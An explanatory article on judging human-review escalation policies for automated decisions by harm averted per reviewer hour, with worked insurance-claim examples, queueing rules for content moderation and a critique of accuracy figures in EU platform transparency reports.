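# Judging escalation policies by harm averted per reviewer hour

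## What is an escalation policy, and how can it choose cases?

An escalation policy is the rule that determines which automated decisions a human reviews. Insurers, banks, hospitals and social media companies run software that makes more decisions than their staff could read. The policy sends a small share of these decisions to a review team, where a reviewer confirms or changes each one, and the rest stand unchanged.

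The share of cases that people review can be very small. Contractors for fee-for-service Medicare, the part of the US public health insurance programme that pays doctors and hospitals claim by claim, processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023. Programmed checks look for missing information, duplicates and services that a provider should not bill together. People review only a small number of claims case by case, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. AAPC, an association of medical coders, cites an older count from the US Government Accountability Office of about 1.4 million reviews in 2012 for more than 1 billion claims, or fewer than one in 700. A check of about 37,500 randomly chosen claims in 2025 still put the improper-payment rate at 6.6%,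 though missing or insufficient paperwork accounted for 68% of improper payments, and a claim with poor paperwork may still be proper.

Social media companies work at a still larger scale. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and that Meta wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them. Even at that low rate, there could be up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces of content.

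In an invented example, a health insurer's system decides 20,000 claims a day. It gets 800 of them wrong, or 4%, paying some claims it should refuse and refusing some it should pay. The insurer loses the amount of the claim when the system pays wrongly, and the patient loses it when the system refuses wrongly. The review team has 100 reviewer hours a day, where a reviewer hour is one hour of human review time, including handling and any second review. Each claim takes six minutes to review, so the team can check 1,000 claims a day, or one in twenty. The day's claims fall into four groups.

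| Group | Claims a day | Wrong automated decisions | Chance that the system is wrong | Cost of one wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unclear claims | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | €100 |
| Large, clear claims | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | €5,000 |
| Medium, doubtful claims | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | €3,000 |
| Routine claims | 17,000 | 150 | about 0.9% | €100 |

Real claims do not come sorted into groups like these. With this grouping, each kind of routing picks a different thousand claims, which makes the differences easy to see. The grouping also determines in advance which policy comes out best, so the example only helps explain a measure and is not evidence for any policy.

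### Three kinds of routing

Most escalation policies score every case and send those above a cut-off to a person. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual arrangement in research on "deferring", which means leaving a case to a person. The organisation can base the cut-off on the team's workload. If the team has time for 5% of cases, the organisation uses the score that only 5% of past cases exceed. Policies differ mainly in what the score measures.

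Uncertainty-based routing escalates the cases in which the system is most likely to be wrong. At the insurer, for example, it would escalate a €100 physiotherapy claim whose treatment code does not match the diagnosis, because the system has a 40% chance of getting it wrong. Stakes-based routing would not escalate this claim because only €100 is at stake. Hybrid routing would not escalate it either, because the expected loss is only €40 (40% of €100).

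Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out how uncertainty-based routing should use a fixed review budget. If a system estimates the probability *p* that each claim is valid, pays claims with *p* above 0.5 and refuses the rest, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *p* for a paid claim and *p* for a refused one. That chance is highest at 0.5 and falls as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so a team that wants as many right decisions as possible should review the claims with scores nearest 0.5. Muric and Minton assume that the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, nine in ten claims scored 0.9 are valid. They also assume that reviewers never err, and they don't consider whether some mistakes do more harm than others.

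A good score can pick out the hard cases with very little human time. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) studies software that looks for animals in wildlife camera photographs and passes about 1% of them to people. The software was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it passed on. The researchers estimated that people would need about 3 hours to review a month's photographs, instead of 302.

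Such scores can miss mistakes on novel cases, which look unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from ambiguous cases, where the available information does not settle the answer. A score near 0.5 is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but a model can be confidently wrong about a novel case. Catching such mistakes may take a separate check of how far the case lies from the training data.

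Stakes-based routing escalates the cases in which a wrong decision would do most harm. It would pick a €5,000 claim for a hospital stay, even with complete paperwork and only a 5% chance that the system is wrong. Uncertainty-based routing would pass over this claim because the system is far less sure about others. Hybrid routing would also pass over it, because its expected loss of €250 is lower than that of the medium claims. Stakes-based routing has the advantage of needing no estimate of the system's reliability. The amount at stake is written on an insurance claim, but the stakes of a social media post are much harder to judge. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* concerns something close to stakes-based routing, in which content gets extra care because of its impact.

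Hybrid routing escalates cases based on both error probability and stakes, in the simplest version by multiplying the two. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of being wrong about a €3,000 claim for an operation because the surgeon's notes and the hospital's bill partly disagree. The expected loss is €600, the highest of any group, so hybrid routing sends the claim to a reviewer. Uncertainty-based routing would use its thousand reviews on the small, unclear claims, and stakes-based routing would use them on the large ones.

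DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, similarly compare the expected costs of acting and escalating. Suppose the system has a probability *q* of being right, a mistake costs *L* and a review costs *r*. Acting without review then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *L*, and escalating is better when that exceeds *r*, assuming the reviewer gets the case right. They tested large language models on records of human decisions in five areas, including loan approval and content moderation. The models behaved as if they had very different thresholds for escalating, and neither architecture nor size predicted a model's threshold. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, in ways that varied by model. This is a problem for both uncertainty-based and hybrid routing, and a hybrid score multiplies any error in the probability by the stakes.

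With a fixed team, the main drawback of reviewing a case is usually that the reviewer can't take another one instead. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this by having escalated cases join a queue for a limited number of experts, so how much one more escalation holds up other cases depends on how busy the experts already are.

Meta uses a hybrid rule to order its review queue. According to the company's account, updated in November 2024, the order depends on how severe the potential harm is, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely the content is to break the rules. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were mild or clearly within the rules. Meta says the new order lets it review the most harmful content first, but gives no figures for the harm this has prevented.

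Some hybrid policies also consider who will review each case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on tumours without pigment. If the doctor does even worse on those tumours, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer, though a policy based on uncertainty alone would pass the case to the doctor. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) applies the idea to fraud detection. Its method estimates how likely human reviewers are to get each case wrong, gives missed frauds and false alarms different weights, and assigns cases to keep the weighted total of errors low without exceeding anyone's workload.

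### Measuring how often decisions are right

Several measures describe how well a system and its reviewers perform together. Suppose the insurer adopts uncertainty-based routing, so its reviewers see the 1,000 small, unclear claims. The last column of the table shows one day's results.

| Term | Meaning | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of cases decided without human review | 19,000 of 20,000, or 95% |
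| Catch rate | The share of wrong automated decisions that a reviewer corrects when shown them | 320 of 400, or 80% |
| False overturn rate | The share of right automated decisions that a reviewer changes to wrong ones | 12 of 600, or 2% |
| Deferral accuracy | The share of escalated cases whose final decision is right | 908 of 1,000, or 90.8% |
| System accuracy | The share of all cases, escalated or not, whose final decision is right | 19,508 of 20,000, or 97.5% |

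The reviewers start with 400 wrong decisions and 600 right ones. They correct 320 of the wrong decisions and miss 80. They also change 12 of the right decisions to wrong ones, which leaves 588. The escalated claims therefore end up with 908 right decisions and 92 wrong ones. Another 400 decisions are wrong among the claims that nobody reviewed, so the day ends with 492 mistakes. Without review, there would have been 800 mistakes and a system accuracy of 96%.

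Catch rate and false overturn rate describe the reviewers, and for simplicity the insurer's reviewers have the same 80% and 2% on every group of claims. Deferral accuracy also depends on which cases the policy sends them. A reviewer who agreed with every automated decision would have a catch rate of zero, but a deferral accuracy of 60% on the small, unclear claims and 95% on the large, clear ones. Muric and Minton's perfect reviewers would have a catch rate of 100% and a false overturn rate of zero. At the insurer, they would add 400 right decisions a day, compared with 308 for the more realistic team.

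Published figures often differ slightly from these definitions. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. This figure is not coverage, because it counts only the content that TikTok found to break its rules, while coverage would also count every post that the software examined and left up. TikTok also said that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions proved correct, a figure that likewise leaves out the violations that its software missed.

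The habit of judging these systems by accuracy grew out of research on pattern recognition. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers in selective classification later studied how few errors a model could make if it answered only a chosen share of cases. In work published in 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to hand cases to a person while accounting for that person's strengths and weaknesses. Their method replaces the fixed penalty that earlier methods applied to every declined case with the loss from the person's own decision.

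Costs have been part of this research from the start. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based model of the reject option. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) use a formula that allows for extra costs that vary from case to case, but they concentrate on the combined error rate of human and machine. The recent work that Palomba and colleagues surveyed likewise judged deferring systems by the final accuracy of the human-AI team.

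Accuracy counts a wrong decision on a €100 claim and a wrong decision on a €5,000 claim as one mistake each, but the insurer's patients would not consider them equal. Harm averted per reviewer hour weights each mistake by the damage it does, subtracts the damage reviewers cause by their own mistakes, and divides the result by the time they spend. The insurer has 100 reviewer hours a day whichever policy it adopts, so the best policy by this measure is the one that leaves the least harm.

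## How is harm averted per reviewer hour calculated?

The calculation starts with the value of a single review. Let *p* be the probability that the automated decision is wrong. If it is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability *c*, the catch rate, and prevents the harm *h* that the error would have done. If the decision is right, which has probability 1 − *p*, the reviewer changes it to a wrong one with probability *b*, the false overturn rate, and causes a harm *h*′. A reviewer who misses an error or confirms a right decision changes nothing. The expected value of the review, *v*, is therefore:

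*v* = *p* × *c* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *b* × *h*′

A policy's score is the sum of *v* over all the cases that people review, divided by the hours they spend reviewing them. The formula uses separate terms, *h* and *h*′, because the two mistakes can do different amounts of harm. For example, a moderator who leaves a death threat online usually does more harm than one who deletes a joke. An organisation has to estimate all of these quantities, which is especially hard for the catch rate and the harms.

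*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) concerns software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. It compares the chance of an error before and after review. In the notation used here, the chance after review is *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*. If the two harms are equal, *v* is the harm multiplied by the reduction in the chance of an error. The paper recommends review when this product exceeds the cost of the review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule for acting or escalating is the special case in which the reviewer never makes a mistake.

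Reviewers make mistakes, so some reviews do more harm than good. When the harms are equal, *v* is positive only if *p* is greater than *b* / (*b* + *c*). A reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false overturn rate of 1% should leave alone any decision with less than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong, even if the review takes no time.

### A worked example

The earlier insurer's reviewers spent six minutes on every claim and were equally good at all of them. A second invented insurer has reviewers whose speed and skill vary. Its system decides 10,000 claims a day, its team has 20 reviewer hours, and a wrong overturn does as much harm as an error left uncorrected.

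| Group | Claims a day | *p* | *h* | *c* | *b* | Minutes per review | *v* | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 1% | $10 | 95% | 0% | 3 | $0.095 | $1.90 |
| Borderline | 1,000 | 30% | $10 | 70% | 5% | 4 | $1.75 | $26.25 |
| Large and confident | 900 | 2% | $1,000 | 80% | 1% | 6 | $6.20 | $62 |
| Large and uncertain | 100 | 25% | $1,000 | 50% | 4% | 30 | $95 | $190 |

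"Confident" and "uncertain" describe the system's estimate of whether its own decision is correct. On average, reviewing a borderline claim prevents 0.30 × 0.70 × $10 = $2.10 of harm and causes 0.70 × 0.05 × $10 = $0.35, for a net $1.75. Each review takes four minutes, so a reviewer can check 15 of these claims in an hour and avert $26.25 of harm. Reviewing a large, uncertain claim averts a net $125 − $30 = $95, and a reviewer can check two in an hour, which averts $190.

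The large and confident claims show how much false overturns matter. Suppose the team reviews 1,000 of them over several days. The system got 20 wrong, and the reviewers correct 16 of those, which prevents $16,000 of harm. They also overturn about ten of the 980 that the system got right, which causes $9,800 of harm. The net gain is $6,200 for 100 hours of work. If the false overturn rate were 2% instead of 1%, the reviewers would cause $3,600 more harm than they prevented.

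With 20 hours a day, the insurer could adopt any of four policies.

| Policy | Claims reviewed in 20 hours | Harm averted a day | Harm averted per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims first | 400 routine | $38 | $1.90 |
| Uncertainty-based: borderline claims first | 300 borderline | $525 | $26.25 |
| Stakes-based: all large claims in order of arrival | About 143 large | About $2,150 | About $108 |
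| Hybrid: highest *v* per minute first | 40 large and uncertain | $3,800 | $190 |

The stakes-based score is the total harm averted divided by the total review time. Reviewing a large claim averts $15.08 of harm and takes 8.4 minutes on average, which comes to about $108 an hour. Averaging the hourly figures of individual cases gives the wrong answer. Nine in ten large claims are confident ones, at $62 an hour, and the rest are uncertain ones, at $190 an hour, so that average is about $75. It is too low because uncertain claims take five times as long to review and fill more than a third of the team's hours.

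The hybrid policy's advantage depends on how long reviews take. If each large and uncertain claim took more than about 92 minutes instead of 30, reviewers would avert more harm by checking the large and confident ones.

### Ranking cases by value per minute

Choosing cases for a team with limited time is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a bag of fixed capacity must be filled with the most valuable set of items. Here the capacity is the team's 1,200 minutes, each claim's weight is the time it takes to review, and its value is *v*. The hybrid policy uses the "greedy" solution, which ranks the claims by value per minute and works down the list until the time runs out, leaving out any with a negative value.

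Choosing claims by value per minute would be the best possible method if reviewers could split a case and get a proportional share of its value. Any other plan would spend some minutes on a claim with a lower value per minute, and moving those minutes to a claim with a higher one would avert more harm. But real cases don't divide this way. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes left and can choose between a 10-minute claim worth $40 and a 30-minute claim worth $95. The shorter claim has the higher value per minute, but taking it leaves too little time for the longer one. Even if the reviewer handles three large and confident claims in the remaining 20 minutes, the total is only $58.60, compared with $95 for the longer claim.

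This loss is usually small. The difference between the greedy total and the best possible total is less than the value of the first case that doesn't fit. For the insurer, that is at most $95 on a day when the team averts $3,800. The loss matters more when each case takes many hours, or when the organisation splits its hours into many short shifts that each end with some unused time.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, make the same point about their own score for ordering reviews, which divides the product of risk, ease of correction and impact by review cost. They add that such a score measures expected benefit only if the risk estimates are calibrated, the other factors are true quantities rather than rankings, and the losses add up across cases. The last condition fails if, for example, correcting one claim reveals a billing fault that affects a hundred others.

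A simulation of food benefits in the United States shows why the ranking needs more than the chance of an error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used government records of payment errors to compare ways of checking cases before payment. In one, a statistical model picked out risky cases and reviewers searched parts of them for mistakes. Each part took 10 minutes, and reviewers had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. In another, an AI system also pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies. Each discrepancy took 5 minutes to review, and if the error was real, reviewers corrected it 80% of the time.

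States with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, so Chohlas-Wood estimated the cost of getting below 6%. In the median state where both approaches succeeded, review labour cost about seven times as much with risk scores alone as with risk scores and AI flags together. It cost three times as much even with a risk score that identified exactly which cases contained errors. A better estimate of *p* could not make up for the slower reviews and lower catch rate without AI flags.

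These speeds and correction rates are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood did not test an actual AI system. For a single real error, the assumptions make a minute spent on a flag 3.2 times as productive as a minute of ordinary searching, so much of the gap follows from them. The simulation also has no false overturns. In one variation, reviewers checked types of error in order of correctable dollars per expected hour, which is very close to *v* per minute. This changed the cost of reaching the target within some states, but not the number of states that AI flags alone could bring below the target.

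The catch rate also depends on how long the reviewer takes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An organisation therefore can't assume that halving review times will double its score, because *c* may fall. If the insurer cut its reviews of large and uncertain claims from 30 minutes to 15, with no change in false overturns, the score would rise only if the catch rate stayed above 31%.

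### Cases that do harm while they wait

In the insurer's example, the harm of an error is a fixed sum that a review either prevents or doesn't. A social media post does harm for as long as people see it, so the order of the queue matters even if reviewers eventually reach every post. The standard rule for such cases in queueing theory is the *cμ* rule. Here *c* is the harm done by leaving a case waiting for an hour, not the catch rate, and *μ* is the number of such cases that a reviewer can finish in an hour. The reviewer takes the case with the highest *c* × *μ*.

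Suppose a post causes 400 harmful views an hour and takes 3 minutes to review, while a video causes 600 and takes 10 minutes. The post scores 400 × 20 = 8,000 and the video 600 × 6 = 3,600, so the post goes first. Reviewing the post first delays the video by 3 minutes, which allows 30 harmful views. Reviewing the video first would delay the post by 10 minutes, which would allow about 67. The rule again ranks items by value per minute of review, but uses the harm of an hour's delay in place of a fixed harm. If reviewers catch only some violations, the ranking should count only the share of the harm they would stop.

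The basic rule is optimal when each case does harm at a steady rate. Van Mieghem extended it to cases where each further hour of delay does at least as much harm as the last. His version ranks cases using their current rate of harm, and he showed that it is nearly optimal when the system is very busy. A related rule, *cμ/θ*, suits cases that stop doing harm on their own, as when people lose interest in a post. It divides by *θ*, the rate at which cases drop out, to rank them by the harm they are still expected to do.

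Both rules can go wrong when nobody knows which posts will become popular. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text post and one video arrive in each period and a reviewer has time for only one item. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, after which half of the videos do no more harm and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods. Both rules always choose the new video, because it does more harm now and is expected to do more later. The text posts then go unreviewed and do 10 units of harm per period.

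The reviewer prevents more harm by letting each video run for one period and reviewing it only if it becomes popular. Each video then causes 3 units of harm. In half of the periods, the reviewer has to review a popular video and misses a text post, which adds an average of 5 units per period. The total is 8 units of harm instead of 10.

Gocmen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, turn this idea into a scoring rule. They add the harm a post is doing now to the harm it is likely to do later, but cap the later harm at the value of a review slot, because a reviewer can still step in if the post spreads. In simulations using viewing records of about 14,000 YouTube videos, a simplified version of this scoring rule needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews than two existing methods to prevent the same number of harmful views. The researchers call this a saving in reviewer hours, although they treat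 all reviews as equally long. They also randomly generated each video's probability of breaking platform rules and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, so the saving on a real platform could be quite different.

The *cμ* rule also needs to allow for software that puts cases in the wrong category. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows that treating the predicted category as the true one puts cases in a worse order. If one in ten posts labelled as mild insults is really a threat, the harm from delaying a post with that label should include a tenth of the harm from delaying a threat. The paper's corrected rule uses the classifier's known error rates to weight the harms in this way.

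### The average hour and the marginal hour

Harm averted per reviewer hour is an average over all the hours a team works. The marginal value is the harm that one more hour would avert, or that the last hour did avert. With 20 hours a day, the insurer's hybrid policy has the same average and marginal value, because the team spends all its time on large, uncertain claims. It would finish all 100 of these in 50 hours and then move on to less valuable reviews.

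| Reviewer hours a day | Harm averted | Average per hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3,800 | $190 | $190 |
| 60 | $10,120 | $169 | $62 |
| 150 | About $15,340 | $102 | $26.25 |
| About 607, enough for every claim | $17,590 | $29 | $1.90 |

The average is useful for comparing policies that use the same number of hours, but it can mislead when the hours differ. The 60-hour team scores lower than the 20-hour team, although it averts more than two and a half times as much harm. Staffing decisions should use the marginal value. If an hour of review costs $40, the insurer should stop adding hours at 140, when the team has finished all the large claims. At 150 hours the average is still $102, but each of the last ten hours costs $40 and averts only $26.25 in harm.

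The marginal value also gives reviewers a cut-off for cases that arrive during the day, when nobody can rank the full list in advance. Suppose reviewing a new kind of claim is worth $50 and takes 20 minutes, which comes to $150 an hour. A team with 60 hours should review it in place of a large and confident claim, but a team with 20 hours should spend its time on claims worth more per hour. *Queue & AI* (2026) has a similar result for a worker who checks AI output while other tasks wait. The level of risk that justifies a check rises as the worker's time becomes scarcer, and falls when missed errors do more harm or checks work better.

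Marginal value falls in the insurer's example because the team takes the best cases first, but it may not fall in practice. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, studied in-person audits by the US tax authority, the IRS, during a period when audit rates fell by 40%. If the IRS had cut its least productive audits, the remaining ones should have brought in more revenue per hour, but revenue per hour hardly changed. The researchers note that the IRS tells auditors to keep a balanced mix of cases, using criteria other than revenue. The insurer's stakes-based policy behaves similarly. It takes large claims in order of arrival, so it averts about $108 an hour on average whether the team has 20 hours or 140.

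### Which hours belong in the denominator

The 30 minutes for a large and uncertain claim should cover everything the team does with it. Suppose the insurer had left out a second opinion that takes another 30 minutes on every fifth claim. The average review would really take 36 minutes, and the score would fall from $190 to about $158. If the second reviewer catches errors that the first one missed, the catch rate should include that improvement.

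Random audits, in which reviewers check randomly chosen cases to estimate what the policy misses, use the same reviewers' time. If the insurer used 2 of its 20 hours for audits, those hours would avert about $29 each and the overall score would fall to about $174. An insurer that recorded the audit hours under another department would still report $190, but its reviewers would have no more time. Reporting audit hours separately is reasonable when two policies need the same audits, but if one policy needs more auditing, the extra hours count toward its reviewer hours.

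The organisation should count time spent on appeals only where the review changes it. If a reviewer causes an appeal by wrongly refusing a claim, the organisation should add the time spent on that appeal to the denominator, and if a reviewer prevents one by correcting a wrong refusal, it should subtract the time saved. Appeals that would have happened under any policy don't affect the comparison.

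The same test applies to the time spent correcting errors. Chohlas-Wood leaves this time out, assuming that a given error takes the same time to correct however it was found. That is fair when two policies correct the same errors. But it would make a policy that finds many small errors look better than it is if each one goes back to the original caseworker for half an hour.

Training, management and office costs usually affect all policies alike, so they rarely change which one is best, but they can determine whether review is worth paying for at all. Boning and colleagues found that wages for auditors' direct hours made up only 20% of the full cost of tax audits. If the insurer's $40 were also a fifth of its full cost, each hour would cost $200, which is more than the $190 that its best reviews avert. But Boning and colleagues also estimated that about 27% of audit costs would stay fixed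 in a major expansion. If the same were true for the insurer, an additional hour would cost about $146, and more reviews of large and uncertain claims would still be worthwhile.

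## Why can a policy that reviews easy cases report the best accuracy?

A team's accuracy score usually includes decisions the system had already made correctly, so a policy can score well by sending reviewers cases that hardly need review. The second insurer's four policies, which each use 20 reviewer hours a day, show how large this effect can be. Without review, the system would make 423 mistakes on its 10,000 claims, an accuracy of 95.8%.

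| Policy | Claims reviewed | Deferral accuracy | Net mistakes removed | System accuracy | Harm averted per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims first | 400 | 99.95% | 3.8 | 95.8% | $1.90 |
| Stakes-based | About 143 | 97.2% | 2.2 | 95.8% | About $108 |
| Uncertainty-based | 300 | 87.5% | 52.5 | 96.3% | $26.25 |
| Hybrid | 40 | 84.5% | 3.8 | 95.8% | $190 |

The net figure is the number of mistakes that reviewers correct minus the number they introduce. The routine policy has the highest deferral accuracy, which covers only the escalated claims, and the hybrid policy has the lowest. Their positions are reversed on harm averted per reviewer hour. The uncertainty-based policy has the highest system accuracy, which covers all 10,000 claims, and the other three score almost the same. The insurer could defend three different policies as its best, depending on the measure it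 chose.

### Credit for decisions that were already right

Deferral accuracy is the share of escalated cases that the system had right before review, 1 − *p*, plus the improvement from review, *p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *b*. Here *c* is the catch rate and *b* is the false overturn rate.

| Policy | Right before review | Improvement from review | Deferral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims first | 99% | 0.95 points | 99.95% |
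| Stakes-based | 95.7% | 1.5 points | 97.2% |
| Uncertainty-based | 70% | 17.5 points | 87.5% |
| Hybrid | 75% | 9.5 points | 84.5% |

The system gets only one routine claim in a hundred wrong. A reviewer who approved all its decisions on those claims without reading them would therefore be 99% accurate, much more accurate than the team that averts the most harm.

A manager who rewarded deferral accuracy would therefore encourage reviewers to add easy cases to their work. Suppose the hybrid team spent half its day on routine claims, reviewing 200 of them and only 20 large and uncertain claims instead of 40. Its deferral accuracy would rise from 84.5% to 98.5%, but the harm it averted would fall by almost half, from $3,800 to about $1,920.

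### Cases that are hard for people too

The hybrid policy also scores badly because its cases are difficult to review. Reviewers catch 95% of the mistakes on routine claims but only 50% on large and uncertain ones. The same problems, such as paperwork that contradicts itself, often make a claim hard for both software and reviewers.

Most of the gap in the example comes from reviewers performing better on some kinds of claims than on others. If they had a catch rate of 80% and a false overturn rate of 2% on every kind of claim, the routine policy would have a deferral accuracy of 97.8% and the hybrid policy 93.5%. The gap would shrink from about 15 points to about 4.

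Hard cases may still be worth reviewing even when reviewers score poorly on them, because the system may do even worse. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) compared doctors with an algorithm case by case, using photographs of the back of the eye that doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. For each photograph, they estimated how likely a doctor and the algorithm each were to be wrong. Their method gives the algorithm the photographs where it has the greatest advantage and divides the doctors' limited time among the rest.

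Doctors working alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time, and the algorithm working alone about 4%. The best division of work between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors were more accurate than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the gain came from giving the easy photographs to the algorithm, which left enough time for several doctors to examine each hard one.

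Sorting photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also did better than either the doctors or the algorithm working separately. But it did worse than using separate predictions of human and machine error, which can distinguish photographs that are hard only for the algorithm from those that are hard for doctors too.

Raghu and colleagues' method could also pick out 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors. A hospital that sent only these to its doctors could report excellent deferral accuracy, but the doctors would have no mistakes to correct and could at best avoid introducing new ones.

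### Equal mistakes and unequal minutes

System accuracy avoids the problem of easy cases because it scores every policy on the same 10,000 claims, but it counts every mistake equally. The routine and hybrid policies both remove a net 3.8 mistakes a day, so they have the same system accuracy, although the hybrid policy averts 100 times as much harm. The uncertainty-based policy removes almost 14 times as many mistakes as the hybrid policy but averts about a seventh as much harm.

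Raghu and colleagues count mistakes in a similar way. They discuss a version of their method that gives an algorithm's error more weight than a doctor's, but it does not give one patient's misdiagnosis more weight than another's.

Deferral accuracy also does not depend on how long reviews take. If each large and uncertain claim took two hours to review instead of 30 minutes, the hybrid policy's deferral accuracy would still be 84.5%, but its harm averted per reviewer hour would fall from $190 to $47.50.

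System accuracy reflects review time if every policy gets the same number of hours, because a team with faster reviews gets through more cases. It no longer reflects review time if the comparison fixes the number of cases instead. Forty routine claims take two hours to review and forty large, uncertain ones take twenty, but coverage is 99.6% either way.

### When the reviewer's verdict counts as the truth

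The figures so far depend on knowing the right answer to every claim, but an organisation often has nothing better than the reviewer's decision. If it treats that decision as the truth, deferral accuracy is 100% however often the reviewer is wrong, because the reviewer's decision is also the final decision on an escalated case.

The same shortcut distorts estimates of how good the system is. Reviewers who see the system's answer first may lean towards agreeing with it (anchoring). Suppose this cut the catch rate on large and uncertain claims from 50% to 25% and left false overturns unchanged. Reviewers would then change only about 9% of the system's decisions on these claims. An insurer that took their verdicts as the truth would conclude that the system was right on about 91% of the claims, when it was right on 75%. Harm averted per reviewer hour would fall from $190 to $65.

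A better check needs a verdict independent of the one being tested. In the eye study, several doctors discussed each photograph and agreed on a grade, which the researchers used as the correct answer. The individual doctors had graded the photographs independently, and the researchers did not assume that these doctors saw the algorithm's answer.

A second reviewer only partly solves the problem if both reviewers learned the same rules. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, points out that the people who audit a social media platform's decisions share its rulebook, training and tools. If the software, the auditors and the appeals staff all misapply a rule in the same way, the audit will overstate accuracy and few appeals will succeed, so the platform's records will show no problem. To test how reliable successful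 appeals are, the paper suggests having people judge a sample of them again without knowing the outcome.

### What platforms report in the EU

Public reporting on content moderation has many of the same problems. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for their automated moderation. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language.

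The law doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argued that its literal meaning, correct decisions divided by all decisions, is unsuitable when one kind of case is much rarer than the other, as rule-breaking posts usually are. They proposed interpreting accuracy as precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed.

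Companies must report all three under the current template, which comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) and has applied since July 2025. They must also give separate figures for each moderation system and explain how they calculated them. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many earlier reports gave no clear method for their statistics, which the new requirements should help fix.

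*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to use the template, which cover eight large platforms in the second half of 2025. Four of the platforms show how far the three measures can diverge.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
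| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |

Snapchat had the lowest accuracy of the eight, but it reported catching 95% of rule-breaking content, compared with 52% for Facebook.

YouTube's figures are possible because rule-breaking posts are rare. If all three figures describe the same million posts, about 10,800 of those posts would break the rules, and the software would catch about 16 of them. It would still be right 98.9% of the time, as would software that removed nothing.

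These numbers may not describe YouTube's real performance. The company reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues say such a large difference raises questions about how to interpret the figures. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable if each counts different posts. Some companies followed the template only loosely. Instead of breaking down their figures by language, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube did so by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown at all.

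A company can also choose what it treats as a correct decision. Agarwal and colleagues note that the rules let it either re-check a random sample of decisions or count every decision that wasn't successfully appealed as correct. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. Under the second method, it would report 95.3% accuracy. If it had rejected half of those appeals, it would report 97.7% without having made better decisions.

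Appeals are more useful for showing that a claimed accuracy is too high. If the platform had promised in advance to get at least 97% of removals right, 47,000 reversals would show that it had failed, unless more than about 36% of the reversals were mistaken. This works even though the people who appeal are not typical users, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only add to the number of errors. But the Digital Services Act doesn't require companies to set such a target, so there may be none to compare the reversals against.

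Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that settles moderation disputes, was able to examine the content in just under 3,000 cases. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of them, according to the German-language article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. People choose which disputes to bring, so the figure doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall.

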